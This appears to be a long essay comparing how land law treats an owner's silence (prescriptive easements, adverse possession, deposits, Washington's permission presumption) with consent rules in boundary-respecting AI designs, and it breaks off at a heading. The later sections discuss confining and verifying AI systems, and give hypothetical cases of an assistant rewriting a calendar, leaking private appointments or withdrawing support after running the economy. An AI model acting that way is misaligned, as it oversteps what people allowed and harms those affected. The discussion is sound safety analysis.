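In *Markfield*, the owner of a house and land at Restronguet in Cornwall sued the occupier, Evans, in August 1990. In January 1999 the court dismissed the case because the owner had not pursued it. Later that year a new owner, Markfield, sued again and argued that Evans could not count the eight and a half years the first case had been pending.

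The Court of Appeal disagreed. Simon Brown LJ held that filing a claim protects the owner only in that case. If the owner sues again, the court counts the occupier's time in possession up to the start of the new case. Otherwise an owner could defeat every squatter by filing a claim every twelve years and doing nothing more.

After a case is abandoned, the owner may still hope to rely on what the occupier wrote in her defence. In *Ofulue and Another v Bossert*, a defence from July 1990 had acknowledged the landlord's title. The owners argued that this acknowledgement continued after that date, but the judgment treats it as applying only on the day the occupiers made it. The time limit for reclaiming the land therefore kept running during the rest of the case.

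For an English easement, dropping the case should do less harm. A trespass claim against a neighbour is at least as clear an objection as a letter, so her use after she receives it should be contentious. But *Markfield* did not concern easements, and she could argue that an owner who gave up the case had also given up the objection. The owner can answer this by writing to her when he drops the case to say that he still objects. Losing the case is riskier, because the court may declare that she has the right.

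Owners who win in court also have to remove the occupier promptly, because possession after the judgment can still support a claim to the land. Under *Breon v. Robrecht* (California, 1897), an ejectment judgment bars claims based on the occupier's earlier possession if the owner sued in time and has enforced the judgment. In a 1918 California Supreme Court case, the Central Pacific Railway had won an ejectment case without recording a notice that the lawsuit was pending. A woman who claimed the land argued that she had not known of the lawsuit. The court rejected that argument but held that her right depended on possession after the judgment, and it accepted a finding of more than fifteen years' adverse possession.

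Landowners who settle a dispute can lose the right to object to a later claim. In *Irwin*, two couples in Osmotherley, North Yorkshire, the Irwins and the Sykeses, each claimed a right of way over the other's land. From about April 2015 to 2019 the Sykeses kept a chain, sometimes padlocked, across their track and put up a sign reading "Private Property Keep Out". In 2021 the Irwins conceded the Sykeses' claim, and in return the Sykeses agreed not to oppose an application by the Irwins for a right of way over the track. When the Irwins applied in 2024, the Sykeses objected, saying they had meant only a right granted by a new deed, not one based on long use. The First-tier Tribunal held them to the plain words of their letter and barred them from taking part, though the Irwins still had to prove their case.

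### Choosing between a letter and a lawsuit

| Who is using the land | Effect of a protest letter | Effect of a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour in England who may gain an easement | Later use is contentious | The owner does not need one to stop time, but it can end the use |
| An occupier in England under the Limitation Act 1980 | None, unless the occupier leaves or acknowledges the owner's title in writing | The owner keeps the claim if he sues within twelve years and pursues that case |
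| A neighbour in Oregon who may gain an easement | None without an act that the neighbour could sue over | Edmonds considered it the only sure way to interrupt the use |
| A neighbour in California who may gain an easement | None unless the neighbour stops | Time ordinarily stops while the case is actively pending |

An English owner who is worried about an easement should normally write before suing, because lawsuits are slow and can widen a quarrel. *Akhtar* included claims of assault and harassment after a confrontation in August 2019, and judgment came almost five years later. The hearing lasted eight days, according to *Paul Wilmshurst Appears in 8 Day High Court Easement Trial* (2024), published by New Square Chambers, to which the Akhtars' barrister belongs. The Akhtars defeated the parking claim, but according to Bayliss, in *Easements*, the court also dismissed their own claim to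 cross the Khans' land, because neither side could prove twenty years' use as of right.

A lawsuit makes more sense if the neighbour replies that she already has a right, or if the owner wants to build and needs the use to end. The owner should check whether the twenty years have already passed before writing, because if they have, a letter may prompt the neighbour to sue, as Smith did.

**Example – an objection in the last month**

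A neighbour starts driving across a field on 1 June 2022.

In England, the owner writes to her at the beginning of May 2042 and tells her to stop. She receives the letter and carries on. Under *Smith*, her use after the letter does not count, so she is about four weeks short of twenty years and gains no easement.

In California, the owner sends the same letter at the beginning of May 2027. She keeps using the land and reaches five years at the end of the month, so she can claim an easement. If the owner had filed a lawsuit instead, the five-year period would ordinarily have stopped running while he actively pursued the case.

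An owner in California or Oregon can still begin with a letter, since many people will stop when asked. But the letter should set a deadline that leaves time to take more effective action if the neighbour ignores it. Mount Carmel sent its letter about 21 months before its time ran out, which was long enough to sue, but it didn't sue in time.

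## Keeping the protection alive and counting what it costs

All these tools work only if somebody notices the use in time, pays for the first step, repeats it when necessary and can prove it to a court years later. The owner's vigilance burden is the time, money, attention and confrontation this takes.

| Tool | What the owner must find out | First cost | Upkeep | Proof needed later | Confrontation |
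|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of permission | Who the user is | A letter | A new letter after either property changes hands | A copy and proof of delivery | Little |
| Sign | Where people come in | Making and putting up the sign | Regular inspection and replacement | Dated, legible photographs | Little |
| Recorded notice in California | The name and address of any neighbour using the land | Recording and registered post | A letter to each new neighbour, to be safe | The recorder's copy and postal receipts | Little |
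| Served notice in Connecticut | Who the user is | An officer's service, and recording | No end date in the statute | The recorded notice and proof of service | Some, because the user can sue at once |
| English highway deposit | The boundaries and existing public paths | A council fee, then another for the first declaration | A declaration every 20 years | The council's register | Almost none |
| Closing for a day | When people use the way | A day at the gate | Every year, to be safe | Photographs and notes | Some |
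| Protest letter | Who the user is | A letter | Another letter if the user changes | A copy and proof of delivery | More |
| Lawsuit | Who the user is and when the use began | Court and lawyers' fees | Pursuing the case to judgment | The court's record | Most |

An owner can make a deposit or post signs without knowing who crosses the land, but has to identify the user before sending a letter or suing. Identifying the user may take longer than writing the letter. A deposit doesn't stop a neighbour from gaining a private right, so an owner whose land is used by both neighbours and the wider public needs at least two measures.

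### What English deposits cost and who makes them

Gloucestershire County Council's *Highways Act 1980, Section 31(6) depositions* lists a fee of £220.24 for a highway deposit covering up to 2 hectares in one place, and £557.27 for a larger or scattered holding. Each renewal costs the same. A landowner statement against a new village green costs £442.01 for up to ten parcels of land, rising to a maximum of £700 for more. Fees vary between councils, according to *Rights of way*, advice from the land agents Strutt & Parker.

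Fees like these are hardest on small landowners. The owner of a half-hectare paddock in Gloucestershire pays the equivalent of £440 a hectare for a highway deposit. At Gloucestershire's rate, the owner of the 12,332-acre Englefield Estate in West Berkshire would pay about 11 pence a hectare.

That acreage comes from *The thirty landowners who own half a county* (2017), published by Who Owns England, a blog that investigates land ownership. The blog combined West Berkshire's unusually full deposit register with other records and calculated that thirty owners, including old family estates, trusts and offshore companies, held 44% of the county. A year later, Shrubsole and Powell-Smith (2018), in *More landowners revealed in our updated map*, used deposits from seven councils to add 760,000 acres to the blog's map of England. The additions included a 23,000-acre grouse moor in Lancashire whose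 extent nobody had mapped before. Landowners who make a deposit therefore lose some privacy as well as paying any council fees, because the deposit makes their ownership public.

Measuring by acreage exaggerates the role of large estates, since one estate can cover more land than hundreds of gardens. The register in Hampshire County Council's *Landowner statements* had 807 entries under the two Acts. They include the Highclere Estate and the Ministry of Defence, but also a cricket ground and a plot behind a house in Blackberry Lane. There are probably fewer than 807 owners, because some have several entries. Redbridge, a London borough, has only 40 rows in its *Deposit Register of landowner statements, highways statements and highways declarations*.

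Even in the countryside, many owners seem not to use the procedure. The law firm Thomson Snell & Passmore writes in *How to protect your land from public rights of way claims* (2026) that "surprisingly few" landowners have made deposits. This is only weak evidence, because the firm gives no figures and sells help with making deposits.

### Forty years on one farm

**Example – three owners and a tenant**

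A 30-hectare farm in Gloucestershire has a track and a large field. Since June 2022, a neighbour has driven along the track, villagers have walked around the field and children have played in it. The table shows what the farm's owners should do over forty years, with council fees at today's rates.

| Date | Event | What the owner does | Council fees | How protection could lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
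| June 2027 | The first owner decides to act | Gives the neighbour written permission, puts up signs, and makes a highway deposit and a landowner statement | £999.28 | He thinks the deposit is all he needs |
| June 2028 | The deposit is a year old | Lodges the first highway declaration | £557.27 | He forgets, because nothing seems to have changed |
| Every year | Inspection | Checks and photographs the signs, and asks who lives next door | None | A sign goes missing, or the neighbour sells her house |
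| June 2035 | First sale | The buyer writes to the neighbour and collects the records | None | The old permission ends and nobody renews it |
| 2042 to 2052 | Tenancy | The landlord makes the tenant responsible for checking signs and reporting new users | None | The landlord stops visiting and the tenant reports nothing |
| May 2047 | Renewals fall due | The landlord lodges a declaration and a new landowner statement | £999.28 | He has never seen the documents from 2027 and 2028 |
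| June 2053 | Second sale | The new buyer writes to the neighbour and collects the records | None | The seller has lost them |
| May 2067 | Renewals fall due again | The owner lodges both documents | £999.28 | Fourteen years after buying, she has forgotten the date |

The council's fees come to £3,555.11, or about £89 a year. If each inspection takes two hours, the owners also spend 80 hours checking the signs.

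A sale puts the letter's protection at greater risk than the deposit's, because a buyer can lodge the next declaration but may have no permission to rely on. If the first buyer does not write in 2035, the neighbour will have driven without permission for twenty years by the end of May 2055. The second buyer, who takes over in June 2053, has less than two years to discover the mistake.

The 2047 renewals are easy to miss because they fall during the tenancy, and Strutt & Parker warn that such dates can pass unnoticed. If the landlord misses both renewals and the signs have gone, the children's use will complete a new twenty-year period in June 2047 and the walkers' in June 2048. Signs with suitable wording would still protect him against both claims, so there is good reason to keep them up after making a deposit.

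As Strutt & Parker caution, the landowner statement may prompt a village green claim, but a claim in 2027 would fail because the children have played there for only five years.

### The records to keep and hand over

A court may have to decide what happened on the farm in 2030 after everybody involved has moved away or died. The owner should keep one file for the land, with a second copy somewhere else, containing:

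- a plan showing every entrance, track and sign
- a log of each inspection, recording who made it, what they found and what they replaced
- dated photographs of every sign, some close enough to read and others showing where it stands
- copies of letters giving, refusing or withdrawing permission, with postal receipts and any replies
- copies of every deposit, statement and declaration, with the council's acknowledgement
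- leases and any written authority for a tenant to put up signs
- notes of closures and of conversations with people who were using the land.

The sign log matters because one photograph proves only that a sign was there on one day. Thomson Snell & Passmore advise that a sign should defeat a claim to a public path if the owner has "consistently maintained" it.

The next renewal date should be on the front of the file. A buyer should ask for the whole file before completing the purchase, since afterwards the seller has little reason to search for it. The buyer should also ask the seller for a signed statement of who has used the land and on what terms.

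### Which owners find this hardest

The first difficulty is knowing the rule. An owner who has never heard of prescription has no reason to keep a sign log or ask the neighbour to sign a letter. The Lake District National Park Authority's *s31 Guidance Notes* (2024) refer owners to the National Farmers Union and the Country Land and Business Association for advice. Farmers and estate owners are probably more likely to belong to one of these than a retired couple with a paddock.

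Absent owners may not notice the use. English judges ask what a reasonable owner who was present would have noticed, so living abroad is a weak excuse. A large estate can pay an agent to visit. Someone who has inherited a distant field probably can't, and an elderly owner who lives beside their land may no longer be able to walk round it.

In England, owners who dislike arguments can rely on a sign or a letter, which spares them the social strain of confrontation described in *Winterburn*. In California or Oregon, they may have to block the way or sue, which is even harder for people with little money.

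### What the people using the land can say in reply

An owner who knows the rule can often object cheaply, as the fees for the Gloucestershire farm show. People who have used a path for twenty years without objection may have chosen their house because of it. Taking the path away then does them more harm than an objection in the first year would have.

The walkers at Hayton Wood in Cumbria are an example. In a statement on their High Court victory, which followed a dispute of about 14 years, the Ramblers (2025) quote Joan Partington, who had campaigned for the paths since 2010. She believed many people thought the paths were already public. Euan Cartwright had lived in the village for 45 years and brought up three children there. The owner, Roxlena, is a company based in the British Virgin Islands.

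Walkers also have to be vigilant, because they must prove their use and they lose witnesses with every year of delay. Cartwright said that some of the original campaigners had died, fallen ill, moved away or lost heart, while newcomers didn't know the paths had ever existed. The walkers could afford the High Court case because the Ramblers paid for it from a legal fund, with contributions from two other charities.

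Walkers also have to find out about an owner's objection, which became harder when notices of highway deposits stopped being compulsory in 2016. In the *Explanatory Note* to the regulations, the government foresaw no significant impact on the private, voluntary or public sector. That may be true of the administrative cost, but walkers now depend on the councils' registers. *Stand and deliver* (Who Owns England, 2017) reports that most councils its author had checked offered little more than a list of names with links to scanned maps.

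The walkers' argument is strong against an estate with a land agent and a solicitor, but weak against an owner who did not know she could lose rights by staying silent. A general rule about silence has to cover both kinds of owner. Legislatures and courts can shift the burden by changing the legal effect of silence, as California and Washington have done.

### How California stopped treating silence as a gift to the public

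In 1970 the Supreme Court of California made it very risky for owners to stay silent while the public used their land. In *Gion v. City of Santa Cruz*, decided together with *Dietz v. King*, it held that owners who had let the public enjoy their beaches for years had given the public permanent rights. The public only had to show that people had used the land for more than five years "as they would have used public land". The court would not presume permission, but an owner could avoid this result by proving that he had given it or had made a genuine attempt to keep people out.

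Critics pointed out that hospitable owners lost control of their land while those who put up fences kept it. The legislature responded in 1971 with section 1009 of the Civil Code (full text on the legal research site Counsel Stack). Legislators found that owners who let people use their land for recreation faced a "threat of loss of rights", and that this was "compelling the owner to exclude the public". They also found that the state should encourage owners to keep their land open.

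Section 1009 therefore provides that no public use after March 1972, when it took effect, can "ever ripen" into a permanent public right. The public gets such a right only if the owner makes an express, written and irrevocable offer and a public body accepts it. Strangers can picnic on an inland ranch for fifty years without the public gaining a right to use it, even if the owner never posts a sign, records a notice or knows that they come.

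One of the two exceptions applies if a public body spends money on visible improvements to the land, or on cleaning or maintaining it for public use, in a way the owner knows or should know about. The body gains a permanent right after five years unless the owner gives express permission or takes reasonable steps to stop it.

The other covers land near the coast, up to 1,000 yards from the high-tide line or as far as the nearest public road, whichever is less. Owners there can protect themselves by recording a notice under section 813, agreeing on public use with a government agency, publishing a statement in a local newspaper every year, or posting section 1008 signs and replacing any that disappear at least once a year. While any of these is in effect, they have to let the public continue appropriate use. The coast matters more to the public than most inland fields do, so it makes sense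 to leave some of the burden on owners there.

In *Scher v. Burke* (2017), the Supreme Court of California settled how far the inland rule extends. Jaime Scher and Jane McAllister owned land in Topanga Canyon and wanted to reach it by two roads across their neighbours' land. Some neighbours had put up gates. Scher and McAllister argued that long use had made the roads public, and that section 1009 did not prevent this because its findings concerned recreation, while they used the roads to drive home.

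The trial judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court did not. Justice Kruger pointed out that the rule refers to "no use", with no exception for roads. She suggested that with such an exception, an owner who doubted he could tell people out for a walk from people taking a short cut might shut everybody out.

Landowners' groups had supported this result. The California Farm Bureau Federation and the California Cattlemen's Association joined a brief by the Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights law firm. In *California high court to decide if its bad law remains a dead letter*, the firm called implied dedication of land to the public "bad law and bad policy".

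The change hurt people who had relied on an open path. According to Justia's summary of *Mikkelsen v. Hansen*, residents won an order stopping the defendants from walling off part of a pedestrian path. While the appeal was pending, *Scher* ruled out reliance on public use after 1972, and both sides accepted that this undercut the trial court's decision at least in part. The residents did nothing wrong by relying on the law as the trial court understood it, but a written right would have been safer.

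*Scher* does not protect an owner against a neighbour who claims a private easement. The Supreme Court disapproved some of the Court of Appeal's statements in *Pulido* that section 1009 is limited to recreation. But it had no easement claim to decide, and it noted that the statutes on recorded notices and signs still matter for prescriptive rights. Berger reports in *California Supreme Court Restricts Implied Dedication Rule* that many large private landowners record such notices.

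### Washington's presumption that neighbours have permission

Washington's Supreme Court has made it less risky for landowners to let neighbours use their land. Justice Owens's opinion in *Gamboa v. Clark* (2015) concerned a gravel road between the Gamboas' alfalfa farm and the Clarks' vineyard in Yakima County. The road was mostly on the Clarks' land. The Gamboas had used it as their driveway since 1992, and had sometimes levelled it and once spread gravel on it. The Clarks, who arrived in 1995, used it to tend their vines. Nobody objected until 2008, when the two families fell out over the Gamboas' dogs and the Clarks' irrigation.

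Washington requires ten years of adverse use for an easement. The trial judge presumed that the Gamboas' use was adverse unless the Clarks could show permission, and he found none. On appeal, the Gamboas lost. Owens held that Washington courts should start by presuming permission in three situations:

- the land is unenclosed
- the land is enclosed or developed, but it is reasonable to infer that the owner put up with the use as a good neighbour
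- the owner built or maintained a road, and the neighbour used it without getting in the owner's way.

The Clarks' case fell under the second. Owens called this "a fairly low bar", and two families sharing a road without trouble was enough to meet it. The Gamboas could have overcome the presumption by showing that they had interfered with the Clarks' use of the road, or that the Clarks had acknowledged the Gamboas' right to use it. The Gamboas had occasionally levelled the road that both families drove on, but this didn't show either.

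Owens wanted owners to feel free to let neighbours use their roads. She quoted an earlier decision to argue that the law should not force an owner into "a dog-in-the-manger attitude" to protect his title. The landowner's counsel in *Sunningwell* had lost with a similar argument about churlishness.

Courts in most American states still presume that someone who uses a neighbour's land does so without permission. *Washington Supreme Court joins courts that reverse the presumption of permissiveness* (Singer, 2015) gives one reason. Someone who uses a strip of a neighbour's driveway may claim either ownership or an easement, which is a right to use it. Courts generally presume no permission when the claim is for ownership, so it can seem irrational to presume permission when the same person asks for less. But there is good reason to treat the two claims differently, because neighbours often let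 each other use a driveway and much less often let each other take over land. Singer himself thinks it seems wrong to punish a neighbour for being accommodating.

*Fantoni*, the Massachusetts case about the path to the waterfront, shows how much it matters which side must prove permission. Singer reports that the dispute began when a walker kicked a neighbour's dog, and that the owner lost because he could not prove the walkers had permission. In Washington, the walkers would probably have had to prove that they did not have it.

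**Example – ten years of silence in two states**

A neighbour starts driving across a field on 1 June 2022. The owner sees her every week, waves, and says nothing about it. In June 2032 they quarrel and he locks the gate.

New York and Washington both require ten years of use. In New York, the court will generally presume that her use was hostile, and a friendly wave is poor evidence that he permitted it, so she will probably keep her route. In Washington, if he used the same route, the court will probably infer that he allowed her use as a good neighbour, and she will lose the route.

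The Washington rule leaves the neighbour to protect herself. If she is about to build a house that depends on the road, she can ask for a written easement, and an owner who refuses has at least warned her. Asking is also a burden, and she may know no more about the law than the owner does, but she knows how much she needs the road and he may not.

Judge Smith (2018), in *Workman v. Klinkenberg*, added that if a use began as a neighbourly accommodation, the claimant must show when and how it became adverse. This may make a half-hearted objection risky. According to Singer, a claimant in Washington can overcome the presumption by showing that the owner tried to prevent the use, although Owens did not list this as one of the ways. If Singer is right, an owner who angrily forbids the driving and then does nothing for ten years could be worse off than one who never objected. An owner in Washington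 who wants to put something in writing should therefore say that the neighbour may cross until the owner withdraws permission.

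## How boundary-respecting AI designs treat consent and silence

Courts in New York and Washington interpret a landowner's silence in opposite ways. Designers of AI systems must also decide how to interpret silence, because many of the people a system affects will never say whether they mind. An AI system with a boundary-respecting design avoids crossing into what belongs to a person or group unless they consent.

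The AI safety writers Andrew Critch, Chris Lakin, and David Dalrymple (who writes as davidad) have developed the idea of boundary-respecting AI. Lakin mentions property rights, but none of them compares boundaries with prescription, so the comparison here is an inference from their proposals.

### How Critch defines a boundary

*«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) defines a boundary as something that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings. Its examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border. The system's own opinion about where it ends is not enough to make a boundary.

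Critch wanted to fill a gap in bargaining theory, which usually assumes that each side has a fixed fallback if talks fail. He points out that a fallback is fixed only if something protects it from the other side, as a home protects somebody who walks out of a negotiation. To identify such a boundary, he would ask whether a physical barrier exists, whether a social convention protects the boundary, and whether the parties would have agreed to respect it before they knew their own positions. The last test could protect someone who has never stated her boundary.

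In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch puts the idea into mathematics. He divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- V, the "viscera", is the system's interior
- A, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the interior mainly controls, such as the system's actions
- P, the passive boundary, is the part that the environment mainly controls, such as what the system perceives
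- E, the environment, is everything else.

Influence should travel outwards through A and inwards through P. Critch calls this arrangement an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest, so that neither part affects the other except through the blanket. The separation is only approximate in practice, so he measures how much influence gets past it in each direction:

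Infil(φ) = Agg over t ≥ 0 of Mut((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfil(φ) = Agg over t ≥ 0 of Mut((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Mut(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knows Z can learn about X from Y. The symbol φ stands for a probability distribution over possible histories of the world. Agg combines the results for every time step t, for example by averaging them or taking the largest.

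Infiltration is how much the environment helps predict the system's next interior state and actions when the system's present interior and boundary are already known. Exfiltration is how much the interior helps predict the next state of the environment and the passive boundary when the present boundary and environment are already known. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* connects exfiltration with privacy. If both measures are zero, the boundary is perfect.

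**Example – an assistant with access to a calendar**

In one example, a woman's thoughts and private calendar count as her interior, the messages she sends as her active boundary, and the messages she receives as her passive boundary. Her AI assistant is part of the environment, and it tosses a fair coin to decide whether she should have a meeting at 9 a.m.

If the assistant writes the result straight into her calendar, infiltration at that step is one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, because no one could have predicted the result from her thoughts, calendar or messages. If the assistant sends her an invitation instead, infiltration is zero, because the result can reach her calendar only through a message she receives and a decision she makes.

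The assistant might also tell one of her colleagues that her Thursday appointment is with a doctor, which she has told nobody. That is exfiltration, because the information gets out even though she never sent it in a message.

Now suppose that on Monday she told the assistant to fill her mornings however it liked. When it writes the result of the coin toss into her calendar, infiltration is still one bit, because the measure doesn't depend on her consent.

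### Where consent comes in

Critch treats consent separately from these measures. He describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. This crosses Bailey's boundary, but Critch does not count it as a violation if Alex lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating and that rule leads Bailey to open up. A decision rule is a function that gives probabilities for a system's next interior state and actions, based on its present interior and boundary.

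In Critch's account, the party whose boundary is crossed has to decide to open it. Failing to notice a crossing does not seem to be such a decision, but Critch does not say what silence means. He gives the example of a man who wants to hug his boss and has to ask first where touching requires consent, but he does not say how long the boss's consent would last.

He does suggest that consent has a limited scope. If a householder lets an electrician in to repair the wiring, the electrician may not hack her thermostat to send emails from her account. Similarly, the licence in *London Tara* let the neighbouring hotel use the road, but not for coaches.

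Lakin collected work by Critch, Dalrymple and others in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023). In *Agent membranes and formalizing safety* (2024), he suggests that people might specify or agree on a minimal "membrane" for each person. If it stayed intact, the person would be largely safe and keep control of what was inside. He thinks it may also be possible to formalise and enforce the boundaries of physical property.

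His compilation includes a computer-security approach developed by Mark Miller, in which only the processes that should be able to read or change a resource have permission to do so. Silence in such a system means refusal, because a process has no access to a resource unless someone has given it permission.

The meaning of silence is less clear for Lakin's membranes. One reply in the comments on his 2024 post argues that people who find others distracting should usually become "less distractible", because other people's boundaries are hard to know and anyone who could declare their own might exploit that power. The reply makes an exception for blowing an airhorn in someone's ear. Apart from such exceptions, this approach would leave the vigilance burden with the person affected, much as prescription leaves it with the landowner.

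In the comments on the compilation, a critic raises a problem with withdrawing consent. An AI system could run the whole economy until people have forgotten how, then stop and let them die, all without crossing anyone's boundary. The reply is that an AI system that had promised its support would be stealing from people by breaking the promise, because they had planned their lives around it. Courts reason similarly when they apply estoppel. In *Sardino*, neighbours kept their road because they had relied on an agreement when they paid for it.

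### Boundaries in Dalrymple's safety specifications

Dalrymple wants to use boundaries to check an AI system's plans before anybody carries them out. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) proposes the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. Roughly, it holds that people can identify a set of understandable features of possible futures, that keeping all of them near zero is feasible, and that doing so would make an existential catastrophe unlikely. He was optimistic about it largely because Critch and Scott Garrabrant had made progress in defining boundaries mathematically.

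According to Lakin's compilation, Dalrymple later proposed confining a superintelligent system and extracting only plans for limited tasks over finite periods. People would have to be able to verify that each plan met safety criteria, including that it did not violate the natural boundaries of humans.

He gave a more detailed test in the discussion below Lakin's 2024 post. The test compares a simplified model of the world, in which influence passes only through the boundary, with a similar model that lets influence go around it. An act pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse relative to the second's.

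Dalrymple applied this test to some hard cases. He thought ordinary speech probably doesn't pierce a boundary, even if it distracts someone, but enclosing an occupied house in concrete probably does. Withholding a cure from a dying person definitely doesn't pierce one, because an omission is not an impact. Destroying all of somebody's food without touching them almost surely doesn't either, so he would add separate goals such as providing food and clean water.

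His test does not specify how a person consents. Dalrymple has acknowledged that a system that protects a patient's boundary too zealously might stop a surgeon from removing a tumour, even though the patient had agreed to the operation. He hoped that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would solve this, but did not see how to work out the mathematics. Lakin noted in *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* (2024) that Critch had not written about the idea online.

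The table sets out how each proposal answers four questions that an owner would ask about a licence.

| Proposal | Who sets the boundary? | How does a person consent? | When does consent expire? | What does silence mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Nobody in particular, since it depends on how influence flows, though conventions can protect it | By deciding to open the boundary, for example after somebody asks | No answer | No answer, though his account of opening a boundary requires a decision |
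| Lakin | People might specify or agree on it | No procedure | No answer | No answer |
| Dalrymple | People who write the specification, with help from AI | No formal procedure | No answer, though the system's tasks have time limits | No answer |

### How a boundary could wear away

None of the three proposes that a person lose protection by staying silent, but Critch's and Dalrymple's definitions could have that effect if a designer applied them carelessly.

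Critch's measures depend on how influence actually flows. Suppose an assistant has rewritten a woman's calendar every day for ten years without her noticing. A designer estimates φ from those years and then searches for the division of the world with the least leakage. The search may class the calendar as part of the environment because the assistant controls it, and her boundary would then have shrunk without her consent.

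Dalrymple's test has a similar weakness because it counts only additional harm to the model's predictions. He says that if somebody is already effectively imprisoned in a house, adding more concrete would not pierce the boundary any further. Advertising, he says, may not pierce it either if it works in ways already typical of human interaction. He considers this a weak point because existing advertising is "already pretty bad". A practice that continued long enough to become typical could therefore pass the test even if the people affected never accepted it.

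This is close to prescription, but a designer could avoid it by fixing the boundary in advance, using a record of what each person is entitled to control, and keeping it there whatever the system later did. A land register does roughly this for ownership, although English law still lets a neighbour gain an unregistered right of way.

### More specific permissions in work from 2026

Recent work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software and other tools, is more specific about what a person has agreed to. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents with long-term access to a person's life, lists six things consent should specify: what the agent may sense, remember, infer, share, recommend and execute. Under that approach, a woman who lets her assistant read her calendar has not agreed to let it remember all her appointments or discuss them with her colleagues.

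Withdrawing permission is harder if several agents are involved. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that one agent may act as though consent were still in effect, and that others may already have stored the person's data. The owner in *London Tara* made a similar mistake but could have checked who owned the building next door, whereas a person may not know which agents have received her data. The paper also warns that an agent may affect bystanders who have never dealt with it and so have had no chance to consent.

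*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) builds on systems that confine an agent to what a particular request allows and prevent later policy changes from expanding its permissions. If a designer applied these limits consistently, a year without complaints would give the agent no new authority, whereas prescription can turn long use of land without objection into a legal right.

A designer also has to make sure that the agent keeps to its permissions. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes proving mathematically that the software between an AI system and the outside world enforces a boundary. The proof covers every action the system can send through that software, regardless of the system's training or strategy. The paper presents this as filling a gap that Dalrymple and colleagues identified in 2024 in work on guaranteed safe AI. But the proof does not show that the right person set the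 boundary.

### Who has to act under three rules

A designer who wants an AI system to respect boundaries can choose between three basic rules.

An AI system can ask before crossing a boundary. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) gave agents a written rule to preserve the boundaries of their principals, the people or organisations they act for. Under this rule, an agent that needed to send restricted material outside had to request approval or use an authorised way of removing the sensitive content. Summarising or translating the material did not lift the restriction.

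Alternatively, the system can cross a boundary unless someone objects. A blocklist used alone works this way, because it allows anything the user hasn't thought to forbid. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists a command blocklist among the controls in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which also has other restrictions.

A system can also be designed to cross a boundary only as far as a recorded permission allows. The same survey reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has network access switched off by default, which protects users who do nothing from unwanted connections. A user who wants the assistant to go online has to allow it.

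| Rule | Who must act? | What if the person never notices? | Can she still refuse after twenty years of silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before crossing | The system must ask, and she must answer before it can cross | It does not cross | Yes |
| Cross unless someone objects | She must notice and object | It keeps crossing | Yes, if silence permits only the crossings that have already happened |
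| Cross only within a recorded permission | Somebody entitled to give permission must record it, and the system must check the record | It does not go beyond the record, but an old permission may remain in force | Yes |
| English prescription, for comparison | The owner must act before twenty years have passed | The use can become a right | No, if the use met the legal conditions |

The second rule is demanding because people have to find out what the system is doing before they can stop it. But it does not by itself recreate the landowner's problem. A woman who discovers after twenty years that an assistant has been moving her meetings may have missed many of them, but she can still tell it to stop, and under this rule it must.

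She would lose it only if her silence also weakened her protection for the future, as it would if the assistant treated twenty years without complaint as permission and then required her to justify withdrawing that permission. Lakin distinguishes violating a boundary, which leaves it in place, from dissolving it, which destroys the person's capacity to control what is inside. A landowner can still keep out a trespasser who has crossed a field once, but prescription takes away the owner's power to refuse that particular use.

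The difference also affects whether people have reason to give permission defensively, as some landowners do. Under the first and third rules, a person who says nothing is already protected, so she has no reason to give it. Giving an assistant permission would expose her to more crossings, and she would have to remember to withdraw it. An expiry date would help if she forgot, because after that date her silence would protect her again.

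### Whether strict consent prevents helpful acts

The main objection to requiring consent is that crossing a boundary is sometimes right. The critic in the comments on Lakin's compilation gives the examples of surgery and killing Hitler in 1940. A consent rule can allow the surgery, because the patient can agree to it, but not the killing. The person replying asks whether a system should try to minimise boundary violations overall, but worries that this comes close to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences.

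Strict consent would also be unworkable if almost everything counted as a crossing. Another critic, in the discussion below Lakin's 2024 post, notes that if a person's membrane included her entire state, other people would pierce it all the time. The framework would then reduce to "implied consent", and the membrane would serve no purpose. A system that relied on implied consent for everyday contact might easily come to treat silence as agreement in more serious cases too.

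One reply is to draw the boundary narrowly. Dalrymple's test already allows ordinary conversation, and it probably allows gifts of food as long as the recipient has the usual control over whether to accept them. But the narrower the boundary, the more harm it leaves out, so he has to deal with the destruction of food supplies separately. An explanation of his approach in Lakin's compilation adds that it would probably not let an AI system prevent all deaths from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary. That seems acceptable for patients who can ask for treatment, but patients who are unconscious or don't know they are ill can't ask.

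Asking first can also go wrong if the system is very persuasive. Dalrymple suggests that one way to prevent psychological harm would be to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. A system under that ban would need a person or a less capable system to ask for consent on its behalf, and that intermediary would need to understand the plan well enough to explain it.

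A person can give permission for routine acts in advance. The woman with the calendar could let her assistant decline meetings that clash with existing ones, but require it to ask before it moves anything or tells anyone why she is busy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* likewise describes having agents ask for consent less often as a practical direction. Estimating how often people would still have to answer, and how carefully they would read the requests, requires evidence about approval prompts.

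Emergencies need an exception, because the person may be unable to answer. A narrow exception does not have to give the system lasting authority. If the woman is unconscious in hospital, her assistant could cancel the next day's meetings and record what it had done. Once she recovers, it should need her permission to cancel any more meetings, even if she never complains about the ones it cancelled.

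## How much checking such AI designs would ask of people

A rule that makes an AI system ask first protects people only if they read what it asks. How much they have to read depends mostly on how often it asks.

### What each consent rule might cost in time

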